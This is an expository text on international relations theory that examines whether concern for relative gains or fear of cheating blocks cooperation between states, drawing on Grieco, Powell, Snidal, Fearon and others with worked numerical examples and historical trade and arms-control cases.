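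Negotiators can also trade concessions. For example, one side accepts a lower limit on a weapon it makes cheaply, and the other opens a market it had protected. The European Monetary System was an attempt to balance burdens and gains among its members. Its predecessor had broken down in the 1970s because Britain, France, Ireland and Italy complained that they were bearing too much of the burden and West Germany was gaining too much.

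An agreement could also restrict what the partner can do with its gains, which lowers k without changing the gap. If the missile treaty described earlier also covered submarines, A would have less reason to mind B's larger savings, though B might then want something in return.

The two obstacles can lead to opposite advice on how binding an agreement should be. A state that fears cheating wants a firm, long-lasting commitment that its partner cannot easily leave, while one that fears a growing gap wants a way out for itself. According to the Knowt notes, Grieco holds that agreements need both firm commitments and escape clauses, along with a way for a disadvantaged partner to have the terms revised. An escape clause may persuade a nervous government to sign, but it also lets a dishonest one leave lawfully once it has what it wanted.

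Inspection does not directly address concerns about relative gains, but it can help indirectly. Governments need to know how large the gap in gains is before they can close it, and each has a reason to understate its own gains and overstate the other's. Independent figures on costs and benefits would help, and collecting them is a different job from looking for violations.

Grieco, in *Cooperation among Nations*, the 1990 book, tested the argument on the Tokyo Round's codes on trade barriers other than tariffs.

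### Lieshout's objections

Grieco's formula does not quite match his verbal rule that a state will stay out of an arrangement if its partners gain relatively more. Lieshout compared the two using a deal that gives one state 25 units and its partner 60. Under the verbal rule, the first state would refuse because it gains 35 units less. But with k at 0.7, the formula gives 25 − (0.7 × 35) = 0.5. Because this is positive, Lieshout concluded that the state would cooperate despite the gap. A small gap, such as a single unit, would matter even less unless k were very large. Grieco had introduced k to show why cooperation is harder than neoliberals thought, but cooperation is easier under the formula than under his verbal rule.

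The formula seems the more sensible of the two. Few governments would give up a large gain because a partner got slightly more, and the 1990 book moved toward this view by saying that gaps must "substantially favor partners" before a state refuses. But the formula no longer simply predicts that unequal gains prevent agreement, because the result depends on the sizes of the gain, the gap and k. In Lieshout's example the state refuses once k passes 25/35, or about 0.71, so a tiny change in k, which is unobservable, can reverse the prediction.

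The formula also leaves out the status quo, which Lieshout thought states compare any agreement with. Comparing U with zero makes sense only if having no agreement is worth zero. If each state in the example would get 10 units without an agreement, the first state should compare 0.5 with 10, and it would refuse at k = 0.7 after all. This is easy to fix, as in the example with payoffs of 3 and 5, which gave each state 1 point if there was no deal.

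The repair can weaken the case for refusing as well as strengthen it. Suppose that B is growing quickly and will get 5 points even without a deal, while A will get 1. No deal is worth 1 − 4k to A, and the unequal deal is still worth 3 − 2k. A should sign at any k, because the deal leaves it 2 points behind instead of 4. A government that worries a lot about its position may therefore have good reason to accept an agreement that favours its rival, if it would fall behind faster without one.

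Lieshout proposed a different way to combine the two concerns. A state gives a weight λ, between 0 and 1, to its own payoff and the rest of the weight to the difference between its payoff and its partner's. This formula ranks outcomes in the same order as Grieco's if λ equals 1/(1+k), so a k of 1 corresponds to a λ of one half. Lieshout also explained where the weight comes from. States care more about the gap when they are close together and nearly equal in power. A much stronger state has little to fear from a weak partner's progress, and the weak partner is reluctant to provoke it. Robert Powell and Duncan Snidal, two other political scientists, also asked in the early 1990s when the concern should be strong.

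Lieshout argued that institutions can also reduce concern about relative gains, because states that specialise within a successful arrangement come to depend on it. They then care more about what they gain from it and less about the gap between their gains and those of others. This would help the neoliberal case, because cooperation could gradually weaken this concern as well as the fear of cheating. But Lieshout also recognised that specialised states are more vulnerable to one another, and a government that depends on a rival for something essential may watch the rival's gains more closely.

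### If only the gap mattered

James Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018) raises a difficulty for the stronger realist claim that states care only about their relative position. In a purely zero-sum world, anything one state gains another loses, so anarchy cannot leave all states worse off.

In the example with A and B, if each cares only about V − W, a deal that gives them 4 each is worth 0 to both. Having no deal, which gives them 1 each, is also worth 0, so neither regrets failing to agree. An arms race that costs both sides the same amount also does no harm by their own standards. The question that started the debate no longer arises, because no agreement could benefit both.

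In Fearon's own model, anarchy leaves all states worse off because they arm against each other. A state that arms to deter its neighbours has less left to consume in peace. Peace is then worth less to it, which makes it more of a threat to its neighbours and gives them reason to arm as well. This is a loss to states only if they care about their own consumption as well as their rank.

Grieco's formula survives the objection, because V keeps some weight in it however large k becomes. But if both states still want more for themselves, any agreement that increases the total can in principle be divided so that both prefer it to no deal. Splitting the extra equally makes each state richer and leaves the gap between them unchanged. A concern for relative gains can therefore explain why two states fail to agree only if something also prevents them from freely transferring payoffs.

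Steven Miller, a political scientist, argues in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) that all gains are relative, because states bargain over divisible goods and whatever one takes the other does not get. In the standard example, two players divide a dollar. Miller is right about the division, but the players can still lose the whole dollar by failing to agree. His argument also leaves out the distinctive part of Grieco's. A player who cares only about money will take 30 cents if the alternative is nothing, but a player with a k above 0.75 will refuse because the other player would get 70.

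Several things can prevent a transfer. Governments may disagree about how much each gains, or voters may not accept payments to a rival. B may also stop paying once A has dismantled its missiles, and if B pays everything in advance, A may take the money and keep the missiles. When unequal gains block a deal, the underlying reason can therefore be that neither side trusts the other to keep the bargain that would even out the gains.

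## When a rival's larger gain becomes a danger

Grieco's coefficient k measures how much a state minds a partner's larger gain, but it does not explain why some governments mind far more than others. In 1991 the political scientists Robert Powell and Duncan Snidal each published a model to try to explain the difference by states' circumstances. Powell focused on how much a state would lose by using force, and Snidal on the number of states.

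### From a larger gain to a threat

The two schools based their predictions on different assumptions about what states want. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced the difference in predictions to the constraints that states face. Miller explains the idea in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* by comparing states with firms. A monopolist usually charges more than a firm with many competitors. Economists assume that both maximise profit, and they attribute the difference in price to the competition each firm faces rather than to the monopolist caring more about money.

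In Powell's two-stage model, each state cares only about its own final total. In the first stage the states can cooperate, and one may gain more than the other. In the second, a state that has pulled ahead may use its advantage to take something from the other by force. Before cooperating, a state therefore has to consider what its partner could do with a larger gain. If fighting would badly harm the attacker, the partner can do little with its advantage, and states behave as neoliberals expect. If fighting would do the attacker little harm, a relative loss in the first stage can become an absolute loss in the second, and states behave as neorealists expect.

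A small example shows how this works. Its treatment of war comes from *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell 1996), a later model in which two states bargain over territory and either can attack instead of accepting an offer. War is a gamble in which the winner takes all the territory and both sides suffer losses from the fighting.

Suppose A and B share a region worth 10, and each holds half. In a war, each would have an even chance of taking all of it and would lose c to the fighting either way. War is therefore worth 5 − c to each side, which is less than the 5 each side already has, so neither can credibly threaten to attack.

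Now they consider a trade deal worth 0.5 to A and 1.5 to B. B would use its larger gain to strengthen its army, raising its chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.6. War would then be worth 6 − c to B, where c is B's cost of fighting. If that is more than 5, B can demand a larger share of the region. A would do better to give B just enough to keep the peace than to fight at worse odds, so B would end up with 6 − c. The table shows what the deal is worth to A for several values of c.

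| B's cost of fighting (c) | Value of war to B | Territory A gives up | Overall value of the deal to A | k that gives the same value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.8 | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 5.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

At c = 0.2, A declines the deal because it stands to lose 0.8 to gain 0.5. At c = 2, A accepts because B's threat is not credible. A's preferences and the deal are the same in both cases, so A's decision changes only because the cost of force does.

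The last column applies Grieco's formula to the same deal. B's gain exceeds A's by 1 point, so with k = 0.8 the formula gives 0.5 − 0.8, or −0.3. An observer who saw A refuse might conclude that A minds being behind, although in this example A cares only about its own territory and income. Powell (1994), in *Anarchy in international relations theory*, suggested that Grieco's formula could be read as a "reduced form", a summary of behaviour that leaves out the circumstances producing it. Powell doubted that Grieco saw it that way, because Grieco seemed to claim that a state's preferences must include a term for relative gains. Only some models require such a term.

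No war takes place in the example. States in Powell's 1996 model also always reach a settlement when they know each other's costs and strength. So a government that doesn't expect an attack can still worry about a rival's gains, because it expects to have to make concessions.

If B kept a promise not to use its new strength against A, the deal would benefit both. But A could not hold B to that promise once B was stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and Fearon (1998) puts such problems at the center of his account of cooperation in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*.

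### Uncertainty and existing shares

Governments seldom know exactly how much their rivals would lose by fighting a war. Suppose A would lose 0.2 and thinks B is equally likely to lose 0.2 or 2. If A could learn the truth before answering a demand, the deal would be worth 0.1 to it on average. But a government that would never fight can make the same demand as one that would. If A always gives way, the deal leaves it 0.3 worse off. If A always stands firm, there is an even chance of a war that leaves it with 3.8 of the region's value instead of 5, and the deal leaves it 0.1 worse off on average. A should therefore refuse the deal, even though B's threat has only an even chance of being real.

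The danger also depends on what the rival already has. Powell found that the probability of war depends on how closely the distribution of benefits matches the distribution of power. When the two are close, neither side can gain enough from fighting to outweigh its losses, and the probability of war is zero. As the gap between them grows, war generally becomes more likely.

Suppose B's cost of fighting is 0.7. After the trade deal, war would be worth 5.3 to B. If B holds half the region, it can demand another 0.3, but if it already holds 5.5, it has nothing to gain from a threat. A rival whose share is small for its strength is therefore more worrying than an equally strong rival with a larger share, and a gain that adds to the first rival's strength makes the problem worse.

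These results come from a model with only two states and a fixed balance of power. Powell acknowledged that many arguments about war concern shifts in power over time and would need a different model. The trade example compares the situation before and after such a shift but leaves out what either state might do during it.

### The number of states

Grieco's formula compares a state with one partner, but most states have several others to consider. Suppose a deal is worth 3 to A and 4 to B. If they are the only two states, A falls behind by 1. Now add C, a third state of equal size that takes no part in the deal and gains nothing. B and C gain an average of 2, which is 1 less than A gains.

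Even a state that cared only about its relative position could therefore refuse the deal if there were two states but accept it if there were three. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, showed that concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states but is a much smaller obstacle when there are more states. The table extends the example, assuming that only A and B gain and that A gives every other state equal weight when comparing itself with them.

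| Number of states | Average gain of the others | A's gain minus that average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 |
| 11 | 0.4 | 2.6 |

In a world of three states, B would have to gain more than twice as much as A before A fell behind the average, and in a world of eleven, more than ten times as much.

The deal looks worse to C, which falls 3.5 points behind the average of A and B. This gives C a reason to join the deal or look for one of its own, so concern for relative gains can encourage agreements as well as prevent them. Snidal concluded that this concern is not enough to support the general realist case against cooperation, but that it may influence who cooperates with whom when a few states dominate.

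Snidal gave the realists more support on the two-state case, where concern for relative gains is a good reason to treat anarchy as a Prisoner's Dilemma. But that concern has much less effect if the absolute payoffs do not already form a Prisoner's Dilemma.

In a Stag Hunt, suppose two hunters get 4 each if both stay, but if only one leaves, that hunter gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Under Grieco's formula, where k is a player's sensitivity to gaps in payoffs, leaving while the other stays is worth 3 + 3k. A hunter who expects the other to stay will therefore stay as long as k is below 1/3. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, a state is tempted to cheat even when k is zero.

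### Grieco's objections and the replies

Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated these results in a joint article, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions allowed him to avoid the realist argument. Snidal defended his analysis and added a proof that relative gains matter less as the number of states increases, even without the assumptions that concerned Grieco.

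The three-state example shows how both could be partly right. It assumes that A worries equally about B and C. If C is small, distant or a reliable friend, A may give B 90 per cent of the weight and C only 10 per cent. The weighted gain of the others is then 3.6, and A falls behind by 0.6. Without C, A would fall behind by 1, so the extra state does reduce the problem. But A would remain behind unless it gave C at least a quarter of the weight. Two great powers that fear mainly each other may therefore behave much as if they were alone, even in a world of nearly two hundred states.

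Grieco called Powell's model constructive but objected that it left out other important reasons states might be sensitive to relative gains. One possible reason is economic pressure. If A comes to depend on B for fuel, B can demand concessions by threatening to cut off supplies, even when there is no prospect of war. Powell's reasoning could cover this case if c stood for what B would lose by stopping its sales. The reasoning would be harder to adapt to a government that wanted to stay ahead for prestige.

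Powell replied by comparing the merits of two kinds of assumption. A modeller can build a dislike of gaps in gains into states' preferences, or can assume that states want only their own gains and work out when their constraints would make a gap threaten those gains. The second approach, Powell's, is easier to test because an analyst can estimate the cost of a war before a government decides whether to sign an agreement. The strength of a government's dislike of a gap, k, can usually be inferred only from the decision itself. Powell's model would be hard to reconcile with a government's refusal of an unequal deal if the partner had no plausible means of coercing it.

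Powell and Snidal each said they were drawing on both realism and neoliberalism. Their practical disagreement with Grieco was about how often conditions make relative gains dangerous.

### Time to respond

In the example of the divided region, A does nothing while B strengthens its army. Morrow (1997) argued in *When Do “Relative Gains” Impede Trade?* that the usual case for worrying about relative gains leaves out the possibility that a state could arm in response. If A could restore even odds by spending 0.3 of its 0.5 gain on its own army, it would still be 0.2 better off and should accept the deal, however little damage war would do to B.

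The same reasoning applies to the missile treaty described earlier, which saves A $10 billion a year and B $30 billion. Suppose A can offset each dollar B spends on submarines with a dollar of its own. If B spends less than a third of its savings on them, A can match that spending and still have money left over. B's larger savings would then be no reason for A to refuse the treaty.

Morrow made this argument about trade, using a formal model with three types of goods. States generally do not spend their whole gain from trade on arms. Unless they spend a large fraction of it, the less favoured state must spend its entire gain to keep up only if the gains are divided very unequally. Morrow concluded that concern for relative gains should not block trade, even between rivals.

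The conclusion is weaker if attack has the advantage. If A needs two dollars to offset each dollar B spends on submarines, B can use up all of A's savings by spending a sixth of its own. Even if A can afford the defence, it may be in danger for four years if B can launch its submarines in two years and A needs six to build the defence. A has more time to respond to a gain that arrives gradually as money than to one that immediately changes the military balance.

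Arming in response can also set off a security dilemma. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017), in *Trading with the Enemy*, modelled two countries that trade while competing for productive resources. In their model, trade reduces each country's incentive to arm if the other's arming stays the same. Opening trade leads the countries to spend less on conflict if they start with a similar mix of resources, but if their resources differ enough, it can lead one to arm more, and trade may then bring no overall improvement.

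### Trade between rivals

Historical evidence on trade suggests that governments often tolerate a rival's gains. *Trading with the Enemy* (Liberman 1996) examines British trade with Germany before the First World War and American trade with Japan before the Second. Both cases suggest that relative economic gains mattered little under multipolarity, when there are several great powers.

Liberman argued that when alliances can change, a state can be less sure that restricting trade will improve its security. He also argued that trade between the countries that threaten each other most is unlikely to produce large relative gains, and that restricting trade can make a potential enemy more hostile. The United States cut off oil to Japan in the summer of 1941, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December. The embargo was part of a wider conflict over Japanese expansion, but it shows why a government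 might hesitate to restrict trade with a rival.

The British and American cases show how governments acted but don't establish that they acted wisely, and both countries later fought the partners they had traded with. Liberman also objected that earlier studies had confused policies meant to protect national security with policies meant to increase prosperity. For example, a government might impose the same tariff to protect its aircraft industry whether it fears a foreign air force or wants jobs and profits.

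Enemies sometimes keep trading after war has begun, when concern about each other's gains should be strongest. *Sleeping with the Enemy* examined seven pairs of states since 1870 and compared their trade before and after wars interrupted normal relations. In most cases, war had no significant effect on their trade, although it sometimes caused a temporary fall.

This is evidence against the claim that states always cut off trade to deny an enemy its gains. But seven pairs are a small sample, and total trade can hide a change in what states sell. A government might ban exports of explosives while still selling cloth.

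In *Trade in War*, the political scientist Mariya Grinberg argues that whether a state trades a product with its wartime enemy depends on how quickly the enemy can convert its gains into military capability and how much revenue the state would lose by stopping the trade.

| | Enemy can convert the gains quickly | Enemy needs a long time to convert the gains |
|---|---|---|
| **Stopping trade would cost much revenue** | Trade, to protect the state's long-term security | Trade, for both reasons |
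| **Stopping trade would cost little revenue** | Do not trade | Trade, because the enemy cannot use the gains in this war |

A state should stop trading in only one of the four situations, when the product would help the enemy during the war and stopping the trade would not badly damage the state's own revenue. If the product will help the enemy only after the war, the state can safely sell it during the war. If stopping the trade would badly damage its revenue, the state may keep selling even a product that helps the enemy now, because it will need money for its future defence.

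### Three conditions

Together, these arguments suggest that a rival's larger gain is most dangerous when there are few important states, an attacker can expect light losses or a decisive victory, and the rival can turn the gain into military power before others can respond.

Force can be worth using despite heavy losses if victory would be decisive. When the region was worth 10 and c was 2, B's threat was empty. Suppose instead that winning would also give B lasting control over A's economy, raising the total at stake to 40. The two sides still begin with equal shares, and the deal still raises B's chance of winning to 0.6. War is now worth 24 − 2, or 22, to B, compared with the 20 it already has. B can therefore demand another 2 points, far more than the 0.5 that A gains from the deal.

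The three conditions do not always occur together. The United States and the Soviet Union were the two dominant powers for most of the Cold War, and each watched the other closely. But nuclear weapons made war between them so destructive that a modest economic gain did not give either side a credible threat to attack. A gain mattered more if it might allow one side to destroy the other's nuclear forces before the other could use them.

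Norway and Sweden did not expect to fight each other, so under Powell's model they should have worried little about relative gains. Norway long resisted Nordic trade cooperation, perhaps because it feared Swedish economic pressure, as Grieco's objection to Powell would allow, or perhaps simply because it was holding out for better terms.

The conditions also suggest remedies besides a side payment. A can make it harder for B to use force by improving its own defences, or the two can arrange for B's gains to arrive slowly enough for A to respond. They can also agree to give B its gains in a form with little military use, although that is difficult with money and would be difficult with a general-purpose technology such as AI. Bringing in a third power may help if A and B both take it seriously as a rival or a possible ally. But states do not reliably unite against a rising power, and Powell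 noted that scholars have cited the expansion of the Roman Empire as a case in which they failed to do so.

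## How to tell the two obstacles apart

In Powell's model, a state worries about a rival's larger gain because the rival cannot credibly promise not to exploit it. The fear of cheating also comes from a promise that nobody can enforce, so the two obstacles can look the same. Fearon grouped them together but argued that the usual remedy for cheating may fail against relative gains. He also described a third obstacle, disagreement over which deal to sign, and scholars sometimes confuse this with relative gains.

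### Where the two fears overlap

Fear of cheating and fear of relative gains are hardest to separate in security affairs, where a government worries about a rival's secret missiles because they would give the rival a lead. In trade, a government may object to cheating simply because it destroys jobs at home, whether or not the cheater becomes dangerous.

Whether a danger counts as cheating or as a relative gain can depend on the agreement's wording. Under the missile treaty described earlier, B may lawfully spend its larger savings on submarines, so A's worry is about relative gains. If the treaty also banned new submarines, the same spending would be cheating, and A would want inspectors in B's shipyards.

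Unequal terms can also make cheating more likely. In the basic Prisoner's Dilemma (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1), a discount factor of one third was enough to deter cheating. If new terms give A 2 and B 4, the discount factor needed to deter A rises to (4−2)/(4−1), or two thirds. A has less to lose by breaking the agreement, even though it does not mind B's gain. Fearon found the same pattern in a more general model, in which agreements between equally powerful states are easier to enforce when the terms are more symmetric. A side payment to A could therefore reassure B that A will comply.

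### When unequal gains really block a deal

Under Fearon's narrow definition, a relative-gains problem exists only if, however the states divide the benefits, at least one prefers no deal because it expects its partner to grow stronger and later take back more than the deal was worth. This can happen only if the states cannot commit not to exploit an advantage the deal creates, and cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves their relative bargaining power.

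In the earlier example of the divided region, the trade deal fails only if B can neither bind itself not to use its new strength against A nor share its gains with A. The deal was worth 0.5 to A and 1.5 to B, and when B's cost of fighting was 0.2, B could use its new strength to take territory worth 0.8. If B could bind itself not to do this, A would keep its 0.5 and sign. If B instead gave A 0.5 of its gains, each would gain 1, the odds in a war would presumably stay even, and A would also sign.

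The first condition makes this a commitment problem, like the fear of cheating. But tit-for-tat, which deters cheating on a tariff agreement, may not help here. If B demands territory, A can cancel the trade deal and deny B further gains, but it cannot take back the army B has already built. Fearon noted a similar difficulty in civil wars, where a faction that gains control of the government under a power-sharing agreement may be able to cripple its opponents with a single violation. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* makes the general point that a game is no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma if one player can eliminate the other.

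Whether the obstacle is fear of cheating or relative gains, tit-for-tat depends on the injured state still being able to retaliate. A fast secret weapons programme defeats it by taking away that ability.

Fearon complained that those who stress relative gains had not explained when the second condition holds. Grieco had already answered a similar objection by arguing that states do sometimes receive unequal gains, and that it is implausible to expect them to routinely bargain the problem away. That is true, but the fact that states signed one unequal deal does not explain why they failed to sign another.

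One possible explanation is that the states cannot agree on the compensation, in which case concern about relative gains blocks an agreement only when bargaining also fails. Another is that they are cautious and cannot predict who will gain more. Suppose a joint research programme is equally likely to put A or B far ahead. The expected gains are equal, so neither owes the other a payment in advance, yet both may refuse because each fears being the loser. They could agree that the winner will compensate the loser, but by then the winner may be strong enough to refuse to pay.

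In the model in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, states can limit their military competition only up to a "war constraint", the point beyond which one of them would find it worthwhile to attack. Two governments might therefore accept a modest cut in weapons but refuse a deeper one on equally fair terms.

### Bargaining over which deal to sign

A bargaining problem arises when several workable agreements would leave both sides better off but they rank them differently. Each side may hold out for the version it prefers and pretend to need a deal less than it does. Fearon argued that nearly every attempt at cooperation starts this way, whether the subject is arms, trade or pollution. States have to choose an agreement before they face the problem of enforcing it.

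Fearon's model joins the two stages. Two states can choose between two deals, and each waits for the other to concede, a contest known as a war of attrition. While they wait, both go without the benefits of cooperation. Once one concedes, they play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma under the chosen deal. If both deals are enforceable and neither side gives way at once, the average wait is

G/(r(L₁ + L₂)).

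G is the extra amount a state gets each year from its preferred deal. L₁ and L₂ are what each state loses each year by having no agreement instead of the deal it likes less. The discount rate, r, measures impatience, so a low r means a discount factor close to 1.

In one of Fearon's examples, the worse deal is worth 5 a year more than no agreement and the better deal is worth 6 more, so G is 1 and each L is 5. The table extends that example to lower discount rates.

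| Discount rate (r) | Average wait | Chance of agreement within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1 year | 63 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 2 years | 39 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 10 years | 10 per cent |

Patient states wait longer because a better deal will benefit them for many years, so a year's delay seems minor. The shadow of the future therefore makes an agreement easier to enforce but also encourages states to hold out for better terms. This complicates the neoliberal case for institutions, since governments have more reason to fight over a regime's rules at the start if they expect it to last.

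The delays in the table are the worst case. The model has other equilibria in which states agree sooner, and it allows only two possible deals. When states can offer any compromise and know the least the others would accept, standard bargaining models usually predict immediate agreement. Uncertainty can cause delay, because a state may hold out to prove that it can manage without a deal, but some models with uncertainty predict none. Fearon therefore expected a long shadow of the future to produce damaging standoffs only in some cases. Talks among many states may also go faster, because a state that holds out risks exclusion from a deal among the others.

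A state holding out for better terms may make the same complaints about unfairness as one that fears its rival. If A rejects a treaty that would save it $10 billion a year and B $30 billion, A may fear that B will spend its larger savings on submarines, or it may think that B would pay $5 billion more to get its signature. Fearon would accept that there was a relative-gains problem only if evidence showed that leaders expected a particular disadvantage to lead to military danger or economic extortion. Concern for the prosperity of a country's own high-technology firms would not count.

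Governments may want their own firms to outdo foreign ones because that makes the country richer. Mearsheimer, like Powell, treated this motive as separate from security, while Grieco included it in realism. Scholars therefore disagree about how often relative gains matter partly because they disagree about what to count. For example, Stephen Krasner found that governments negotiating over global communications worried little about cheating but argued hard over terms. Mearsheimer cited this as evidence that relative gains matter, while Fearon doubted the connection.

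### How far apart the schools are

Mearsheimer argued that a workable agreement has to overcome both fears. Rivals can reach one if its terms roughly reflect their relative power and satisfy their concerns about cheating, as Cold War arms control agreements did. He doubted that institutions help when states care strongly about relative gains, and found no sign that institutionalists thought otherwise.

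Keohane and Martin replied that disputes over distribution can make institutions more important. When states cannot agree on which of several deals to adopt, an institution can make one of them the obvious choice (a focal point, in game theory). It can also publish information, such as allies' military spending, that helps members check whether gains are balancing out over time. Institutions can also link issues, as the European Community did during the Falklands War of 1982. Each member worried that others would profit by trading with Argentina while it kept to the sanctions. The Community helped reduce that fear, but according to Martin's research it contributed more by linking the sanctions to a separate dispute over members' budget payments.

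These are good answers to a bargaining problem but weaker ones to a true relative-gains problem, because accurate figures on a rival's military spending do not stop the rival from using its forces and may confirm that it is pulling ahead. Keohane and Martin accepted that institutions would not matter between two states whose interests conflict completely. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* criticises them for listing what institutions can do without explaining how. Fearon suggested some mechanisms: past agreements create precedents, rules determine who can make which offers, and a failure that endangers a whole regime hurts governments more than losing one deal.

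Other scholars thought the schools were closer than they seemed. According to Fearon, Charles Glaser's *Realists as Optimists* (1994) argued that neorealism, rightly understood, predicts cooperation in some circumstances. Glaser (2012) explained that a state's choices should depend on its motives and how easily it can defend itself, as well as on its power. Distance, water or nuclear weapons can protect a state from a much richer adversary, so it can safely let a rival gain more. Mearsheimer, reviewing a later book of Glaser's, objected that the theory tells states how they ought to behave but does not explain how they do. In *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026), he still held that competition between great powers is endemic.

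In *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation*, first published in 1999, Jervis (2003) also argued that scholars had exaggerated the gap. He thought the two schools disagreed mainly about how much conflict is avoidable. Looking at the same arms race, a neoliberal is more likely than a realist to think that the two sides missed an agreement both would have preferred. Legro and Moravcsik (1999) were less pleased by the convergence. They argued that contemporary realists had kept little more than the idea of rational states under anarchy, which liberals and institutionalists share.

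If the schools differ mainly over how often each obstacle matters, the useful question is which one is at work in a given case.

### A test with two questions

Suppose government A has refused an agreement that would benefit it. An analyst can ask separately whether A would still refuse if compliance were perfectly visible and whether it would still refuse if the gains were equal.

| If compliance were visible | If the gains were equal | Likely obstacle |
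|---|---|---|
| A signs | A refuses | Fear of cheating |
| A refuses | A signs | Unequal gains: A fears B's advantage or wants a larger share |
| A signs | A signs | Both fears together, though neither would be enough alone |
| A refuses | A refuses | Both fears, each enough alone; or hard bargaining; or a preference for racing |

The unequal deal used earlier shows how the two fears can produce each result. It gives A 3 and B 5, and each gets 1 without it. Under Grieco's formula, A values the deal at 3 − 2k if B complies. Suppose being cheated is worth −4 to A, visibility removes the risk of cheating, and a side payment can give each side 4. A signs if it values the deal at more than 1.

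| Chance that B cheats | k | Value to A as offered | With visible compliance | With equal gains | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0.7 | −1.2 | 1.6 | 0 | 4 |
| 30 per cent | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 30 per cent | 0.7 | −0.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 4 |
| 50 per cent | 1.2 | −1.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 4 |

With a 30 per cent risk and a k of 0.7, negotiators can choose whichever remedy is cheaper. If they choose inspectors and A signs, an observer might wrongly conclude that fear of cheating had been the only obstacle.

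With a 50 per cent risk and a k of 1.2, A refuses after either change alone but signs after both. So when a government would refuse after either one, the next step is to imagine making both. If it would still refuse, it probably either wants more than an equal share or prefers an arms race to any limit. A government that wants a larger share has terms it would accept, and it should become more flexible as delay becomes more harmful to it. One that prefers to race has no such terms, though it may hide this by making demands it expects the other side to reject.

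If government A refuses to sign when compliance is visible but signs when the gains are equal, it may fear B or may want more for itself. An analyst can separate these motives by asking whether A would sign if B's gain shrank and A's stayed the same. For example, B might have to give $20 billion of its $30 billion in savings to a disaster fund. That would reassure A if it feared B's submarines, but would offer A nothing if it wanted the money.

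Visibility removes A's fear of cheating only if A has enough time to respond after it sees a violation. If the time is too short, A may refuse the agreement even though it can see everything, and its refusal would then be weak evidence that it worries about relative gains.

Equal gains must also mean gains that leave relative power unchanged, which is Fearon's condition. Suppose the missile treaty saves $40 billion a year in total, and B can build submarines at half of A's cost. If each got $20 billion and spent it all on submarines, B could build twice as many as A. For both to build the same number, A would need about $27 billion and B about $13 billion.

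Analysts can rarely observe these hypothetical cases, but they can look at what happened when a new satellite improved monitoring or one side offered a payment. But solving one problem can expose another. Better monitoring may lead to harder bargaining, because states have more reason to contest an agreement's terms once they expect it to hold.

The records of negotiations can mislead too. In Fearon's model, states that expect every possible deal to break down have no reason to bargain seriously, and may talk only for show or not at all. Serious negotiations therefore tend to occur where enforcement already looks manageable, and their records will be full of arguments over terms. Signed treaties are also a biased sample, because governments may choose limits shallow enough to enforce. To correct for this, Fearon proposed studying a whole field, such as arms control, over a long period to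 see whether leaders believed that poor enforcement was preventing valuable agreements, and whether they tried to improve enforcement.

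## Which obstacle blocked past negotiations

The first important nuclear limits that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted covered things each could watch from a distance, which suggests that fear of cheating mattered a great deal. Taken at face value, negotiating records make this fear look minor, because negotiators usually argue about terms and less often about whether the other side will cheat. They also seldom say openly what they fear a rival would do with a larger gain. American documents from the 1950s show officials who distrusted Soviet promises and, separately, did not want to give up an American lead.

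### What the records leave out

Fearon collected several studies of economic talks in which fear of cheating hardly appears. Robert Putnam and Nicholas Bayne found little sign of it at the 1978 Bonn summit, where the leading market economies tried to coordinate their policies. Michael Webb, who studied such coordination over a longer period, found that governments argued mainly about who would bear the costs of adjustment.

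Trade talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) followed the same pattern. In the Kennedy Round, which ended in 1967, the main concessions came only when the US government's authority to negotiate was about to expire. Until then, each side had a reason to wait in case the others offered more. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, the United States and the European Community let a similar deadline pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies.

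These cases are the kind of biased sample that Fearon warned about. Suppose two rivals could both gain from ten different limits but believe they could not police seven of them. They negotiate over the other three, sign one and fail to agree on the terms of two. A historian who reads the transcripts will conclude that disputes over terms caused both failures. Fear of cheating prevented seven of the nine missed agreements, but the transcripts don't show this because the rivals never negotiated over those seven.

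### Trade between allies

Trade between the United States and the European Community in the 1980s is a hard test for realism because the two seem unlikely to have feared each other's gains. They shared an enemy in the Soviet Union, expected to keep trading with each other, and could take complaints to the GATT. Grieco himself expected k, a state's sensitivity to a gap in gains, to be low between long-standing allies. If unequal gains obstructed agreement even between allies, they should matter more between enemies.

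Grieco's *Cooperation among Nations* applied the test to the Tokyo Round's codes on non-tariff barriers, such as product standards and government purchasing rules. For 1980 to 1987, it examined how well the parties complied with the codes and settled disputes, and how they tried to write further rules. Separating the two helps because cheating would show up mainly as compliance problems. If governments keep a code but refuse to extend it, something else may be holding them back.

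Grieco concluded from unpublished archival material that realism explained the record better than neoliberal institutionalism, because governments had held back for fear that their partners would gain more. In a passage that Milner quotes, Grieco suggested that institutions may have disputes, or even collapse, because of a failure to achieve "a balanced sharing among partners of the gains and costs".

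Fearon accepted that the Americans and Europeans had bargained hard for advantage but found little evidence that either side feared military threats or economic extortion. Grieco seemed to agree that military considerations were not at issue. Keohane, Snidal and Liberman made similar criticisms. As evidence for realism, Michael Mastanduno's study of American policy towards Japan has the same weakness, since he wrote that the immediate concern was "not military security, but economic well-being".

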